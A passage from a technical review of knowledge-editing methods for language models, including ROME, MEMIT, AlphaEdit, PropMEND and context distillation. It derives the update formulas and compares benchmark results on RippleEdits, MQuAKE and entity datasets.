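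The loss contains no questions about the company's founder or headquarters, so the optimisation won't correct a new value that disturbs those facts but not the "is a" prediction.

### The update formula

Given $k$ and $v$, the new matrix follows from a formula:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}.$$

$W$ is the old second matrix and $W'$ is the new one. $Wk$ is the layer's old output for McDonald's, so $v - Wk$ is the correction to that output. $C = KK^{\top}$ is a square matrix recording which directions are common among the layer's keys and which tend to occur together. The numerator is a column times a row, which makes the change rank-one, and the denominator is a single number that scales it.

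The formula solves a least-squares problem with one constraint. ROME computes the $W'$ that minimises $\|W'K - V\|^2$, the total error on the old associations, subject to $W'k = v$ exactly. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $W'C = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k^{\top}$, where $\Lambda$ is an unknown vector. The old matrix $W$ was also a least-squares solution, so $WC = VK^{\top}$. Subtracting this from the equation for $W'C$ gives $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k^{\top}$, so $W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^{\top}$. The constraint $W'k = v$ then gives $\Lambda = (v - Wk) / \big((C^{-1}k)^{\top}k\big)$.

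A case with two dimensions shows what the change does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, let $k = (1,0)$ and let $v = (0,1)$. The old matrix maps $k$ to itself, so the correction is $(-1,1)$, and the update is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, as intended. It still sends the key $(0,1)$ to $(0,1)$, because that key is at right angles to $k$. But the key $(0.8,0.6)$, which is similar to $k$ and used to come out unchanged, now gives $(0,1.4)$, because the edit adds 80% of the correction for $k$ to its output.

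For any key $q$, the share of the correction that it receives is

$$s(q) = \frac{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}q}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}.$$

If the key for another burger chain resembles the key for McDonald's, the edit also shifts the model's output for that chain towards Robert Sterling. Meng and colleagues found that this side effect was small for single edits. GPT-2 XL gave the correct object a higher probability than the new one for 78.1% of neighbouring subjects before editing and for 75.4% afterwards.

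The matrix $C$ reduces the leak on average by steering the edit away from directions that many keys share. Suppose the two coordinates tend to occur together, so that the off-diagonal entries of $C$ are 0.5 instead of 0. The key $(0.8,0.6)$ then receives half of the correction instead of four fifths, but $(0,1)$, which the first edit left alone, now receives $-0.5$ of it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) states this trade-off exactly. If keys follow a normal distribution with mean zero, ROME's update is the one that adds the least total variance to the layer's output while still producing $v$ for $k$. This result applies to typical text and gives no particular protection to the subject's closest neighbours.

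The true list of keys is unavailable, so the program estimates $C$ by running the model over Wikipedia. Meng and colleagues sampled 100,000 vectors for ROME, after which an edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ROME's successor, MEMIT, used 44 million vectors per layer, or 36 hours of computing for GPT-J, but that most of this was unnecessary. $C$ has an inverse only if the sample contains at least as many independent vectors as a key has dimensions, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. About twice this minimum gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J nearly the same editing scores as the full sample, while Llama2-7B needed about ten times the minimum.

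An edit can also miss prompts it should affect, which is the opposite of a leak. When a paraphrase produces a key that differs from the stored one, the share $s(q)$ falls and the old answer may survive. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, suspect that this is why edits to later layers of GPT-J generalise badly. On 100 counterfactual edits, moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 lowered the score on the original prompt only from 100 to 94, but lowered the score on paraphrases from 99.5 to 73. On a stricter test, which required the model to produce the new answer to a reworded question, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 31.7% for one group of facts and from 79.7% to 28.1% for another.

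### Thousands of edits

ROME's constraint covers one new fact. Repeating the procedure for each further fact works badly, because every edit leaks a little into the others. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert many facts together. They stack the new keys into a matrix $K_1$ and the new values into $V_1$, and compute

$$W' = W + (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}.$$

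$C_0$ is again a covariance of old keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones. With a thousand new facts the change can have rank one thousand, so the term "rank-one editing" fits ROME better than it fits the later methods based on it.

MEMIT also fits new associations only approximately. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes the new association as an equality, while MEMIT adds the error on the new associations to the quantity it minimises. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT would map $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$, halfway between the old output and the new one. It would also halve the unintended change in the output for the similar key.

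To make up the difference, and to keep the change to each matrix small, MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, identified by causal tracing. For each fact, the program uses gradient descent to find a vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the desired one. Because this changes the input to the higher layers, the program runs the model again before editing layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap. It continues upwards in this way until it edits layer 8 to try to close the rest.

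MEMIT can add far more facts than ROME. After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with true facts from zsRE, a question-answering benchmark, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of direct prompts and 89.7% of paraphrases. With ROME, applied one fact at a time, the figures were 21.0% and 19.6%. The model's accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT, and 0.9% after ROME. Plain fine-tuning also did far better than ROME, with 69.6% on direct prompts.

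In practice, facts arrive over months, and MEMIT also has trouble adding them in sequence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT edits GPT-J one fact at a time, scores on neighbouring facts decline steadily, as they do with ROME, although ROME forgets almost three times as many of its own earlier edits.

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to prevent an edit from changing the values of other keys. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and look for directions in which these keys have almost no component. For these directions, they use the eigenvectors of the keys' covariance matrix whose eigenvalues are below 0.01. They build a projection matrix $P$ from these eigenvectors and allow only changes of the form $\Delta P$. If $K_0$ holds the protected keys, then $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, so the edited matrix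 returns the old value for each of them. A further term protects the keys of earlier edits.

The method was tested on LLaMA3 (8B) with 2,000 counterfactual edits made in sequence. Each score is the percentage of cases in which the model gave the right one of two objects a higher probability, so guessing would score about 50.

| Method | Direct prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
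| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit is clearly the best of these, but it still loses more than 20 points on neighbouring facts despite its guarantee that old knowledge stays intact. That guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and it is approximate even for those, because the edit can use directions whose eigenvalues are small but not zero. MEMIT's weakness depends on the model. After the same number of edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.6 on direct prompts and 95.5 on paraphrases.

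Protecting some keys exactly restricts the edit and can disturb other keys. In the small example, suppose the edit must leave $(0.8,0.6)$ untouched and still send $k=(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. It can then act only along the direction $(0.6,-0.8)$, and it has to act strongly because $k$ has a component of only 0.6 in that direction. The key $(0,1)$, which plain ROME left alone, now goes to $(1.33,-0.33)$. If the edit has to protect both keys, no direction remains and it can't add the fact. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and much more room, but each protected key still uses some of it.

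### From where a fact is read to where to change it

Proponents of locate-and-edit methods usually argue that the middle MLPs supply the fact, because restoring their output at the subject's last token brings the answer back. Since the MLPs' weights produce that output, they infer that the weights store the fact and should be edited to change it. Meng and colleagues offered ROME's success as confirmation, since edits generalised best at the subject's last token and in the same middle layers that tracing had picked out.

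That comparison used averages over many facts. If the argument is right, an edit to a single fact should also work best in the layer where tracing finds that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing put many of them well outside the early-to-middle layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet edits in those usual layers still worked. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer for the ROME edit explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

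Edit success varied little within a layer, so tracing had little variance to explain. Success here means the share of the possible rise in the new object's probability that the edit achieved, and ROME averaged over 96% in every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also found that tracing explained little when they used paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, other editing methods or GPT-2 XL. They then changed the task to bring it closer to tracing. The closest variant, Fact Forcing, trains the model to give the correct answer even when noise hides the subject. Tracing helped noticeably only in this variant, where it explained about 3% more of the variance.

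*Does Localization Inform Editing?* suggests that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where it is stored, because information accumulates in the residual stream and a strong enough addition at one layer outweighs what the others add. As the paper puts it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

The update formula supports the same conclusion. It guarantees $W'k = v$ for any matrix $W$ and any nonzero key $k$. In the two-dimensional example, $W$ was the identity matrix, which held no facts, and the edit still worked exactly. The formula doesn't guarantee that some value $v$ will make the later layers produce the new answer, but such a value seems to exist for a wide range of layers.

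Makelov and colleagues explain why in more detail. The key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 dimensions and the output only 1,600, so at least 4,800 directions in the key are idle, meaning that they have no effect on the output. Some of these may still differ between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Other directions could change the answer but are normally dormant, with about the same value for both buildings. An intervention along a mixture of an idle and a dormant direction uses the difference in the idle one to activate the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues found such interventions for factual recall. These often changed the answer, but the effect vanished when they removed the idle component. Swapping the MLP's entire activation, which should carry the fact if the layer stored it, barely changed the prediction. They then showed that over many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, an intervention of this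 general kind closely approximates a ROME edit. So a rank-one edit can work by activating a path that the model didn't use before, though they don't show that every ROME edit works this way.

A result outside fact editing supports the same caution. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model more truthful by adjusting 16 attention heads that an earlier method had selected. Adjusting 16 randomly chosen heads worked about as well when the best possible adjustments were used.

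Tracing can still be useful for choosing a layer. The finding of Hase and colleagues concerns differences between facts, and a developer may need only one good layer for the whole model. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) searched every layer for every fact and found that a single fixed layer usually came close to the best choice for each. With a ROME variant on GPT-2 XL, the best fixed layer scored 98.7% on counterfactual edits, against 100% for the individually best layers and 94.2% for the layer picked by tracing. Tracing did worse on Wikipedia biographies, where its layer scored 68.9%, against 82.6% for the best fixed layer. Across the paper's comparisons, tracing generally did better than a random choice but worse than a gradient-based method that needs less compute.

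How well tracing agrees with editing success also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two across the layers of two models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. Papers also differ on whether to use tracing. *Moir* (2026) still uses it to choose MEMIT's layers in OLMo2 and Llama-3.1, while *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) considers the step hard to justify given the resources it requires.

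The best evidence that an edit's location matters comes from tests that go beyond direct prompts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) trained different parts of several models to remove or replace facts. Training only the components that look facts up produced changes that held better across question formats, had fewer side effects and were harder to undo by retraining. Edits in many places can make a model repeat a new fact, but how well the edit holds up may depend on whether it changed the old lookup or only overrode it. ROME's high scores on direct prompts don't show which of these happened.

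### A triple or a text

For each fact, someone has to give ROME three things: the subject, which determines the token where the program reads the key; a prompt that stops just before the object; and the object itself. For example, the prompt could be "The CEO of McDonald's is" and the object "Robert Sterling". If a news item adds that the board appointed him because sales had fallen, that reason has no obvious subject, relation and object, so someone must either break it into triples or drop it.

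Distillation accepts any text that the teacher can process, though it also needs a transfer set. It trains the student on whatever consequences of the fact show up in the teacher's probabilities. ROME instead fits its value to one target after one prompt, with random openings for variety, so any consequence that the edited model gets right comes from how the later layers use the new value. After Meng and colleagues moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included "the stunning Loch Lomond", and GPT-J put Edinburgh's castle nearby. Neither edit had trained the model on a sentence about the island's surroundings.

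## What ripple-effect tests measure, and how in-context facts score

The sentence about Loch Lomond is one consequence of one edit, and nobody had decided beforehand what would count as a success. To measure propagation, an experimenter has to list an edit's consequences in advance and ask about each one. Cohen and colleagues did this for several thousand edits in RippleEdits, now a widely used benchmark. Their questions cover each edit's ripple effect and nearby facts that should stay the same.

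### Six criteria

In the worked example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling by adding (Prince, sibling, Nicholas Carminowe). Carminowe is a member of Parliament and has a sibling named John. Prince already has a sister, the singer Tyka Nelson. Prince's mother is Mattie Shaw, and he founded Paisley Park Records.

| Criterion | What it tests | Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
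| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the logic of the relation | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Prince, John Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The edit plus a fact about the new object | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Member of Parliament, singer |
| Compositionality II | A fact that leads to the subject, plus the edit | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe, Tyka Nelson |
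| Subject aliasing | The edit under another name for the subject | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Nicholas Carminowe, Tyka Nelson |
| Preservation | Older objects of the same relation | Who are Prince's siblings? | Tyka Nelson must remain |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | Mattie Shaw |

For an edit $(e, r, o^*)$, compositionality I adds the step $(o^*, r_2, x)$ after the edit, so the path runs from $e$ to $o^*$ to $x$. Compositionality II adds the step $(e_2, r_2, e)$ before the edit, so the path runs from $e_2$ to $e$ to $o^*$.

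The same scheme works for the Sterling fact. Asking which company Robert Sterling runs would test logical generalization. Asking where the chief executive of McDonald's went to university would test compositionality I, and asking who runs the company that sells the Big Mac would test compositionality II. The preservation criterion doesn't apply here, because a company normally has one chief executive and the new one replaces the old.

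A ROME edit takes effect at the subject's name, so logical generalization and compositionality II should be difficult for it because their questions don't contain that name. The relation-specificity question does contain it, so the edit may also change the answer about Prince's mother.

### How the benchmark scores a model

Cohen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, an open database of triples. RippleEdits has 2,000 edits with recently added facts, 1,000 with false facts about randomly chosen entities, and 1,000 with false facts about popular entities. Popular entities have many recorded connections, so a false fact about one should have more consequences.

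A question counts only if the edited model gives the new object when asked directly and the original model could already recall the other facts the inference requires. If the original model couldn't recall that Carminowe sat in Parliament, the edited model's failure to name the professions of Prince's siblings doesn't show that the edit failed to propagate.

These conditions are sensible, but they make scores harder to compare. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) point out in *PropMEND* that the conditions give every model and method a different set of questions. A method that succeeds only on easy edits is tested only on questions about those edits. Without the conditions, though, a low score may just reflect what the model doesn't know. In Liu and colleagues' example, a model learns that Keir Starmer is prime minister but has never known the names of Starmer's siblings, so it can't name the prime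 minister's siblings, however well the edit has propagated.

### The 2023 results

Cohen and colleagues found that the in-context baseline, the simplest method, did best overall. On average, it beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and by 29 points on LLaMA-7B.

Prompting is still an imperfect standard of comparison. GPT-3 with the new fact in its prompt scored only 33.3 on logical generalization for the recent facts. Cohen and colleagues sorted failures by whether the model kept its old answer, abstained or produced something irrelevant, and GPT-3 often abstained. If the only fact in the prompt is that Carminowe is Prince's sibling, "unknown" is a cautious answer to a question about Carminowe's siblings, but it counts as wrong on the benchmark.

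In context distillation, a student trained on a teacher that abstains will learn to abstain too. A method could in principle beat the in-context baseline, so the baseline's score isn't an upper limit on propagation.

### A comparison from August 2026

The models in those tests are now old, and AlphaEdit did not exist yet. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, ran several methods on the same 100 RippleEdits edits, with the same questions for each. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

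| Method | Propagation | Preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 4.3 | 37.2 | 15.2 |
| ROME | 16.5 | 10.7 | 14.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 20.6 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| WISE | 5.1 | 32.5 | 14.2 |
| INLAY | 34.6 | 17.0 | 28.7 |
| Fact retrieved into the prompt | 45.3 | 40.8 | 43.8 |

The preservation column covers facts about the same subject that should stay the same, and the combined score gives propagation twice the weight of preservation. WISE stores its edits in a separate memory module that the model uses while generating text. INLAY, Singh's own method, leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps a table of edits. When a question resembles a stored edit, INLAY raises the probability of each token of the stored answer in turn.

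The prompt scored far higher than the other methods, as it had in 2023. ROME raised propagation from 4.3% to 16.5%, but it also destroyed most of the model's ability to answer other questions about the subject, and its combined score was slightly below that of the unedited model. With only 100 edits, the small differences between ROME, AlphaEdit and the unedited model could easily be noise, but the gap between any of them and the prompt is too large to be.

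Results on GPT-J were similar, with combined scores of 39.6 for the prompt, 14.1 for AlphaEdit and 13.1 for ROME. The exception was WISE, which scored slightly higher than the prompt on propagation, 47.7 to 45.7, but only 7.3 on preservation. WISE's edits accumulated from one test to the next, whereas Singh restored the weights after each ROME or AlphaEdit edit.

### Why the scores don't line up across papers

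The unedited Qwen model answered only 37% of the preservation questions correctly. If Singh had kept only facts that the model already knew, this figure would have been close to 100%. So Singh's absolute scores aren't comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues, though the methods can still be compared with one another.

Other papers report different numbers for the same methods. *SUIT* (2025), which presents a variant of locate-and-edit, follows the benchmark's standard procedure on 100 popular edits. AlphaEdit scored 21.0 on logical generalization, 48.2 on compositionality I, 0.0 on compositionality II, and 100 on both subject aliasing and preservation. MEMIT scored only 13.1 on subject aliasing. Those questions ask for the edited fact itself, so MEMIT apparently had trouble with the edits as well as their consequences.

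Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, report a much higher logical generalization score for AlphaEdit, between 60.4 and 60.5 on each of three models. This is probably mainly because, for every requested edit, they also generated related facts that ought to change and had each method write those into the model too. A good score therefore partly shows that a method can store several related facts at once, and it isn't directly comparable with scores from tests in which the model receives one fact and has to work out the rest.

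Adding the neighbours didn't make the other criteria easier. AlphaEdit scored 62.6 on subject aliasing with LLaMA3, compared with 100 in *SUIT*. Huang and colleagues made the 839 edits in sequence, ten requests at a time, so later edits could damage earlier ones.

They also measured how often an edit broke a fact that the model had answered correctly before. Averaged over five methods on GPT-J, this happened to about 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The damage was greater when the keys of these facts pointed in a similar direction to the edited fact's key. The formula for the share $s(q)$ predicts this, but the comparison used naturally occurring facts, which may also differ in other ways.

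The ranking of the criteria by difficulty varies between papers. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the hardest category, and the GPT-3 result is consistent with that. In *SUIT*, compositionality II is harder than logical generalization. Huang and colleagues found that every method they tested scored lower on multi-step reasoning than on logical generalization.

The overall score also depends on whether it is averaged over questions or over the six criteria. When Liu and colleagues drew 500 edits at random from RippleEdits for a test set, they got 5,223 questions, of which 1,982 tested relation specificity and only 230 tested logical generalization. Averaging over questions therefore gives logical generalization about 4% of the weight, while averaging over criteria gives it a sixth.

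A software setting can cause larger errors than any of these choices. Singh ran the competing methods through EasyEdit, a common toolkit, and found that one option restores the original weights before returning the model, so any answers generated after that come from the unedited model. A separate bug invalidated an earlier round of Singh's RippleEdits comparison.

### Answers that appear in the edit

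INLAY's propagation score of 34.6% in the table, about twice ROME's, is odd. By Singh's account, INLAY can only recite a stored answer and can't combine it with anything else, because it acts on the output probabilities after the model's reasoning is over. Such a method should do badly on a test of reasoning unless many of the answers can be recited.

Liu and colleagues found that a correct answer appears word for word in the edit for 31.9% of the questions in their test set. This figure includes the many relation-specificity questions, whose answers are hardly ever in the edit. Among the four criteria that test propagation, the share is 46% (1,373 of 2,959 questions).

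The share of questions that have the new object as an answer depends on how each criterion works. It is 100% for subject aliasing and compositionality II, where the new object is always an answer. For logical generalization it is 55.2%, because reversing a relation such as "sibling" makes the edit's subject the answer. For compositionality I it is only 11.7%, because the answer is usually a further fact about the new object.

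Liu and colleagues scored the two groups of questions separately to see how much this matters. They used Llama-3.2-1B, lightly trained on trivia questions to give short answers, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer was right. They tested every method on the same unfiltered questions. "Fine-tuning" in the table means training all the weights on the sentence that states the edit.

| Questions | Answer in the edit | Unedited | Fact in the prompt | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | PropMEND |
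|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 55.2% | 13.5 | 31.9 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 25.0 |
| Compositionality I | 11.7% | 11.0 | 24.9 | 10.4 | 14.6 | 27.7 |
| Compositionality II | 100% | 9.3 | 22.6 | 89.3 | 11.6 | 85.7 |
| Subject aliasing | 100% | 8.2 | 39.2 | 93.0 | 16.2 | 82.1 |
| All with the answer in the edit | 100% | 11.6 | 36.7 | 76.0 | 17.0 | 75.7 |
| All others | 0% | 9.2 | 22.4 | 7.8 | 12.7 | 22.4 |

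Fine-tuning scores very high on compositionality II and subject aliasing, but it does worse than the unedited model on questions whose answer isn't in the edit. In the last row of the table, the prompt scores nearly three times as high as fine-tuning, which suggests that the prompt propagates facts better. Pooling the two groups of questions would suggest the opposite, because fine-tuning then scores about 39% and the prompt about 29%.

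The fine-tuned model may have learned little more than to say "Nicholas Carminowe" whenever someone asks about siblings. RippleEdits wouldn't catch this directly. Its relation specificity criterion tests Prince's other relations, and its preservation criterion tests Prince's other siblings, but neither tests the siblings of someone unconnected to the edit. Snell and colleagues' student models took a similar shortcut with the index numbers.

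A question can require an inference even when its answer appears in the edit. To get from Paisley Park Records to Carminowe without copying, the model has to know who founded the label. But a correct answer to a compositionality II question could come from either inference or copying, so the questions in the last row of the table are better evidence for propagation.

These results aren't perfect evidence either. Liu and colleagues accept any valid answer, so a model could correctly answer the question about the professions of Prince's siblings with "singer", which was already true of Tyka Nelson before the edit. MEMIT's low scores are also hard to interpret. It scored only 16.2 on subject aliasing, so many of its edits probably failed to store the new fact at all, as in *SUIT*.

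Scores are also low when the new fact is in the prompt. The model correctly answered only 39.2% of the questions that named the subject differently. A model with 1 billion parameters apparently makes poor use of its prompt, so matching the in-context baseline on this model means much less than matching it on a larger one.

The usual automatic scoring rule can also inflate scores, because it looks for a correct answer anywhere in the combined text of the question and response. On the preservation questions, the unedited model scored 51.1% under this rule but 10.4% when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, because some questions already contained a valid answer. This may partly explain high preservation scores in papers that use string matching.

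### Training an editor to propagate

PropMEND is the only weight-changing method in the table that does about as well as the prompt on the harder questions. It builds on MEND, which trains a second network (a hypernetwork) to turn an ordinary training gradient into a better edit.

The method depends on the fact that a weight matrix's gradient at a single token has rank one. If $u$ is the vector entering the matrix and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector coming out, the gradient for the matrix is $\delta u^\top$. The hypernetwork takes in the two vectors and returns modified versions of them, and the program changes the matrix to

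$$W' = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned step size. For a sentence with several tokens, the program adds up one such term per token. ROME computes the two vectors of its update separately for each fact, while MEND learns from thousands of other edits how to transform them.

PropMEND trains its hypernetwork so that the edited model answers questions about the new fact's consequences, whereas the original MEND trains for answering paraphrases of the fact. This change accounts for most of the difference in performance. In one test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a version of the hypernetwork scored 56.7% on propagation questions when trained on consequences and 10.6% when trained on paraphrases.

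That test used a new benchmark, Controlled RippleEdit, which Liu and colleagues built to address some weaknesses of the old one. Each edit is a short story about an invented person or company, linked to three well-known things. For example, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. A question might ask for the currency of the country where Jacobson was born. The answer isn't in the story, but the model almost certainly knows it, since the unedited Qwen model correctly answered 91.2% of the corresponding direct questions, such as what the currency of the United States is.

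| Entities and relations in the test | Unedited | MEMIT | Fact in the prompt | PropMEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen in hypernetwork training | 8.0 | 16.0 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| New entities | 6.8 | 16.1 | 59.4 | 34.7 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 13.9 | 58.6 | 33.3 |
| Both new | 9.1 | 9.6 | 51.9 | 17.7 |

The first row shows that changing the weights can make a new fact about as usable as putting it in the prompt, which is evidence against the claim that facts in the weights can't propagate. But when both the entities and the relations are new, PropMEND's score drops by 46 points, compared with only about 11 for the prompt. The hypernetwork seems to learn mostly how to change the weights for the kinds of question it was trained on.

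A larger hypernetwork and more training helped as long as either the entities or the relations were familiar. With about 20 times as many hypernetwork parameters and 30,000 training edits instead of 4,000, PropMEND reached 98.5% in the first row of the table, 42.2% with new entities and 42.9% with new relations. When both were new, it scored 17.8%, almost the same as before. The method also takes substantial resources to set up, because the hypernetwork is as large as the model it edits. Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time.

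### Longer chains: MQuAKE

RippleEdits tests each edit with many kinds of question, while MQuAKE, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2023, concentrates on multi-hop questions. *K-Edit* (2025) describes a version with 3,000 questions, each with two to four hops and one to four counterfactual edits. One question is where the broadcaster of *True Detective* has its headquarters. One edit changes the broadcaster from HBO to ABC, and another moves ABC's headquarters from New York City to Los Angeles, so the correct answer becomes Los Angeles.

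Los Angeles is also the object of the second edit, so a model with both edits in its prompt could get the question right by choosing the only new city there. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new object of an edit is itself the final answer in 1,852 (62%) of the cases in this version, known as MQuAKE-CF-3k.

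Whether models do this depends on the method. RAE, which retrieves edits into the prompt, averaged 78.8% over the whole benchmark on Qwen2.5-7B and 95.0% on the cases with the answer exposed, which implies about 53% on the rest. EditCoT, which also leaves the weights unchanged, scored 64.3% on the exposed cases, close to its overall average of 62.6%.

Wu and colleagues then added irrelevant edits to the prompt, so a model that picks an answer by its appearance is more likely to be wrong. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-7B to give only a final answer and another to reason about which edits mattered. With only relevant edits in the prompt, the two scored about the same, 92.0% and 93.8%. With the largest number of irrelevant edits, the first fell to 38.4% and the second to 87.5%. The usual in-context baseline is given all the relevant facts and no others, which a real system with thousands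 of stored edits could not count on.

On the same model, ROME scored only 12.0% on two-hop questions, 8.8% on three-hop and 5.5% on four-hop. Exposed answers should make the benchmark easier, so they can't explain these low scores. They do make the prompt's lead harder to interpret, because the prompt shows the model the answer and an edit to the weights does not.

### No distillation score on RippleEdits

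MQuAKE has scores for context distillation, which belong with the other results on replaced beliefs. A literature search up to December 2026 found no test of plain context distillation on RippleEdits, though one may exist. Some distillation methods are designed specifically for editing. For example, *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) uses a teacher that has the new passage in context to supply tokens the student can't yet produce.

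The closest published evidence comes from Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*. They tested on WikiData-counterfact, whose portability questions, according to *InComeS* (2025), cover logical generalization, subject aliasing and reasoning in the manner of Cohen and colleagues. Their loss for a question $q$ and context $c$ has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FT}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c,q)\,\|\,p_\theta(x\mid q)\big).$$

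The first part is ordinary fine-tuning on the new answer. The second is context distillation with forward KL, where the teacher at every step is the current model with the context, rather than a frozen copy, and the student is the same model without the context. GPT-4 wrote the contexts from the facts.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, this combined method scored 73.5% on portability, compared with 42.5% for ROME and 44.2% for MEMIT. A fine-tuning baseline that trained the same layers without a teacher scored 72.4%, so little of the difference can be credited to distillation. On a second set, with recent facts, the combined method scored 61.0%, fine-tuning 59.3% and ROME 36.6%.

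In the setup closest to ordinary context distillation, where the teacher was frozen, giving the teacher the context raised portability on the counterfactual facts only from 69.9% to 70.1%. When the teacher changed during training, the context raised the score from 67.3% to 73.5%. Qi and colleagues didn't report a score for the unedited model with the fact in its prompt, so we can't tell from their results how much of the in-context benefit the training recovered. They also didn't separate out the questions whose answers appear in the edit. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning did well on those questions without any sign of inference.

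## Distilled facts about new entities and documents

A new fact should be easier to inject when the model has never read about its subject, because there is no older answer to displace. Padmanabhan and colleagues started with this case in 2023. Their study seems to be the first test of whether distilled facts propagate, since they knew of no earlier work that used distillation to edit a model's knowledge.

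### Filling gaps in sentences about new entities

They used two existing test sets. Entity Inferences has 170 multiple-choice questions about 85 entities. In one question, the model learns that *Dracula* is a drama horror television series and has to complete "Dracula makes me" with "scared" instead of "athletic". To measure specificity, they also asked the model about the other entities, on which its accuracy should not change.

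ECBD (Entity Cloze by Date) consists of Wikipedia sentences with a few words missing. The main version has 1,000 sentences about 153 entities that originated in 2022. One sentence says that the Californian fire service lists the cause of the Mosquito Fire as under "investigation", which is the missing word. The definition of the Mosquito Fire describes a large wildfire but doesn't mention causes, so the model has to combine the definition with information it already has about wildfires. The score is the model's perplexity on the missing words.

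The definition contains the answer for 92 of the 170 questions in Entity Inferences, but for only 29 of the 1,000 sentences in ECBD. ECBD therefore largely avoids the problem of copied answers that affects RippleEdits.

The Entity Inferences columns below give GPT-Neo's accuracy in per cent, and the ECBD columns give perplexity. A dash marks a missing combination.

| Method | Entity Inferences, edited entity | Entity Inferences, other entities | ECBD, GPT-Neo | ECBD, GPT-2 XL | ECBD, LLaMA-2-7B |
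|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 34.1 | 34.1 | 31.0 | 32.9 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7 | 18.3 | 28.5 | 30.0 | 9.0 |
| MEND | 41.8 | 34.4 | 35.2 | – | – |
| MEMIT | – | – | – | 32.6 | – |
| Distillation, model's own continuations | 61.8 | 32.6 | 26.0 | 27.6 | 8.0 |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5's continuations | 65.9 | 32.5 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 7.8 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0 | 34.1 | 21.9 | 24.0 | 7.2 |

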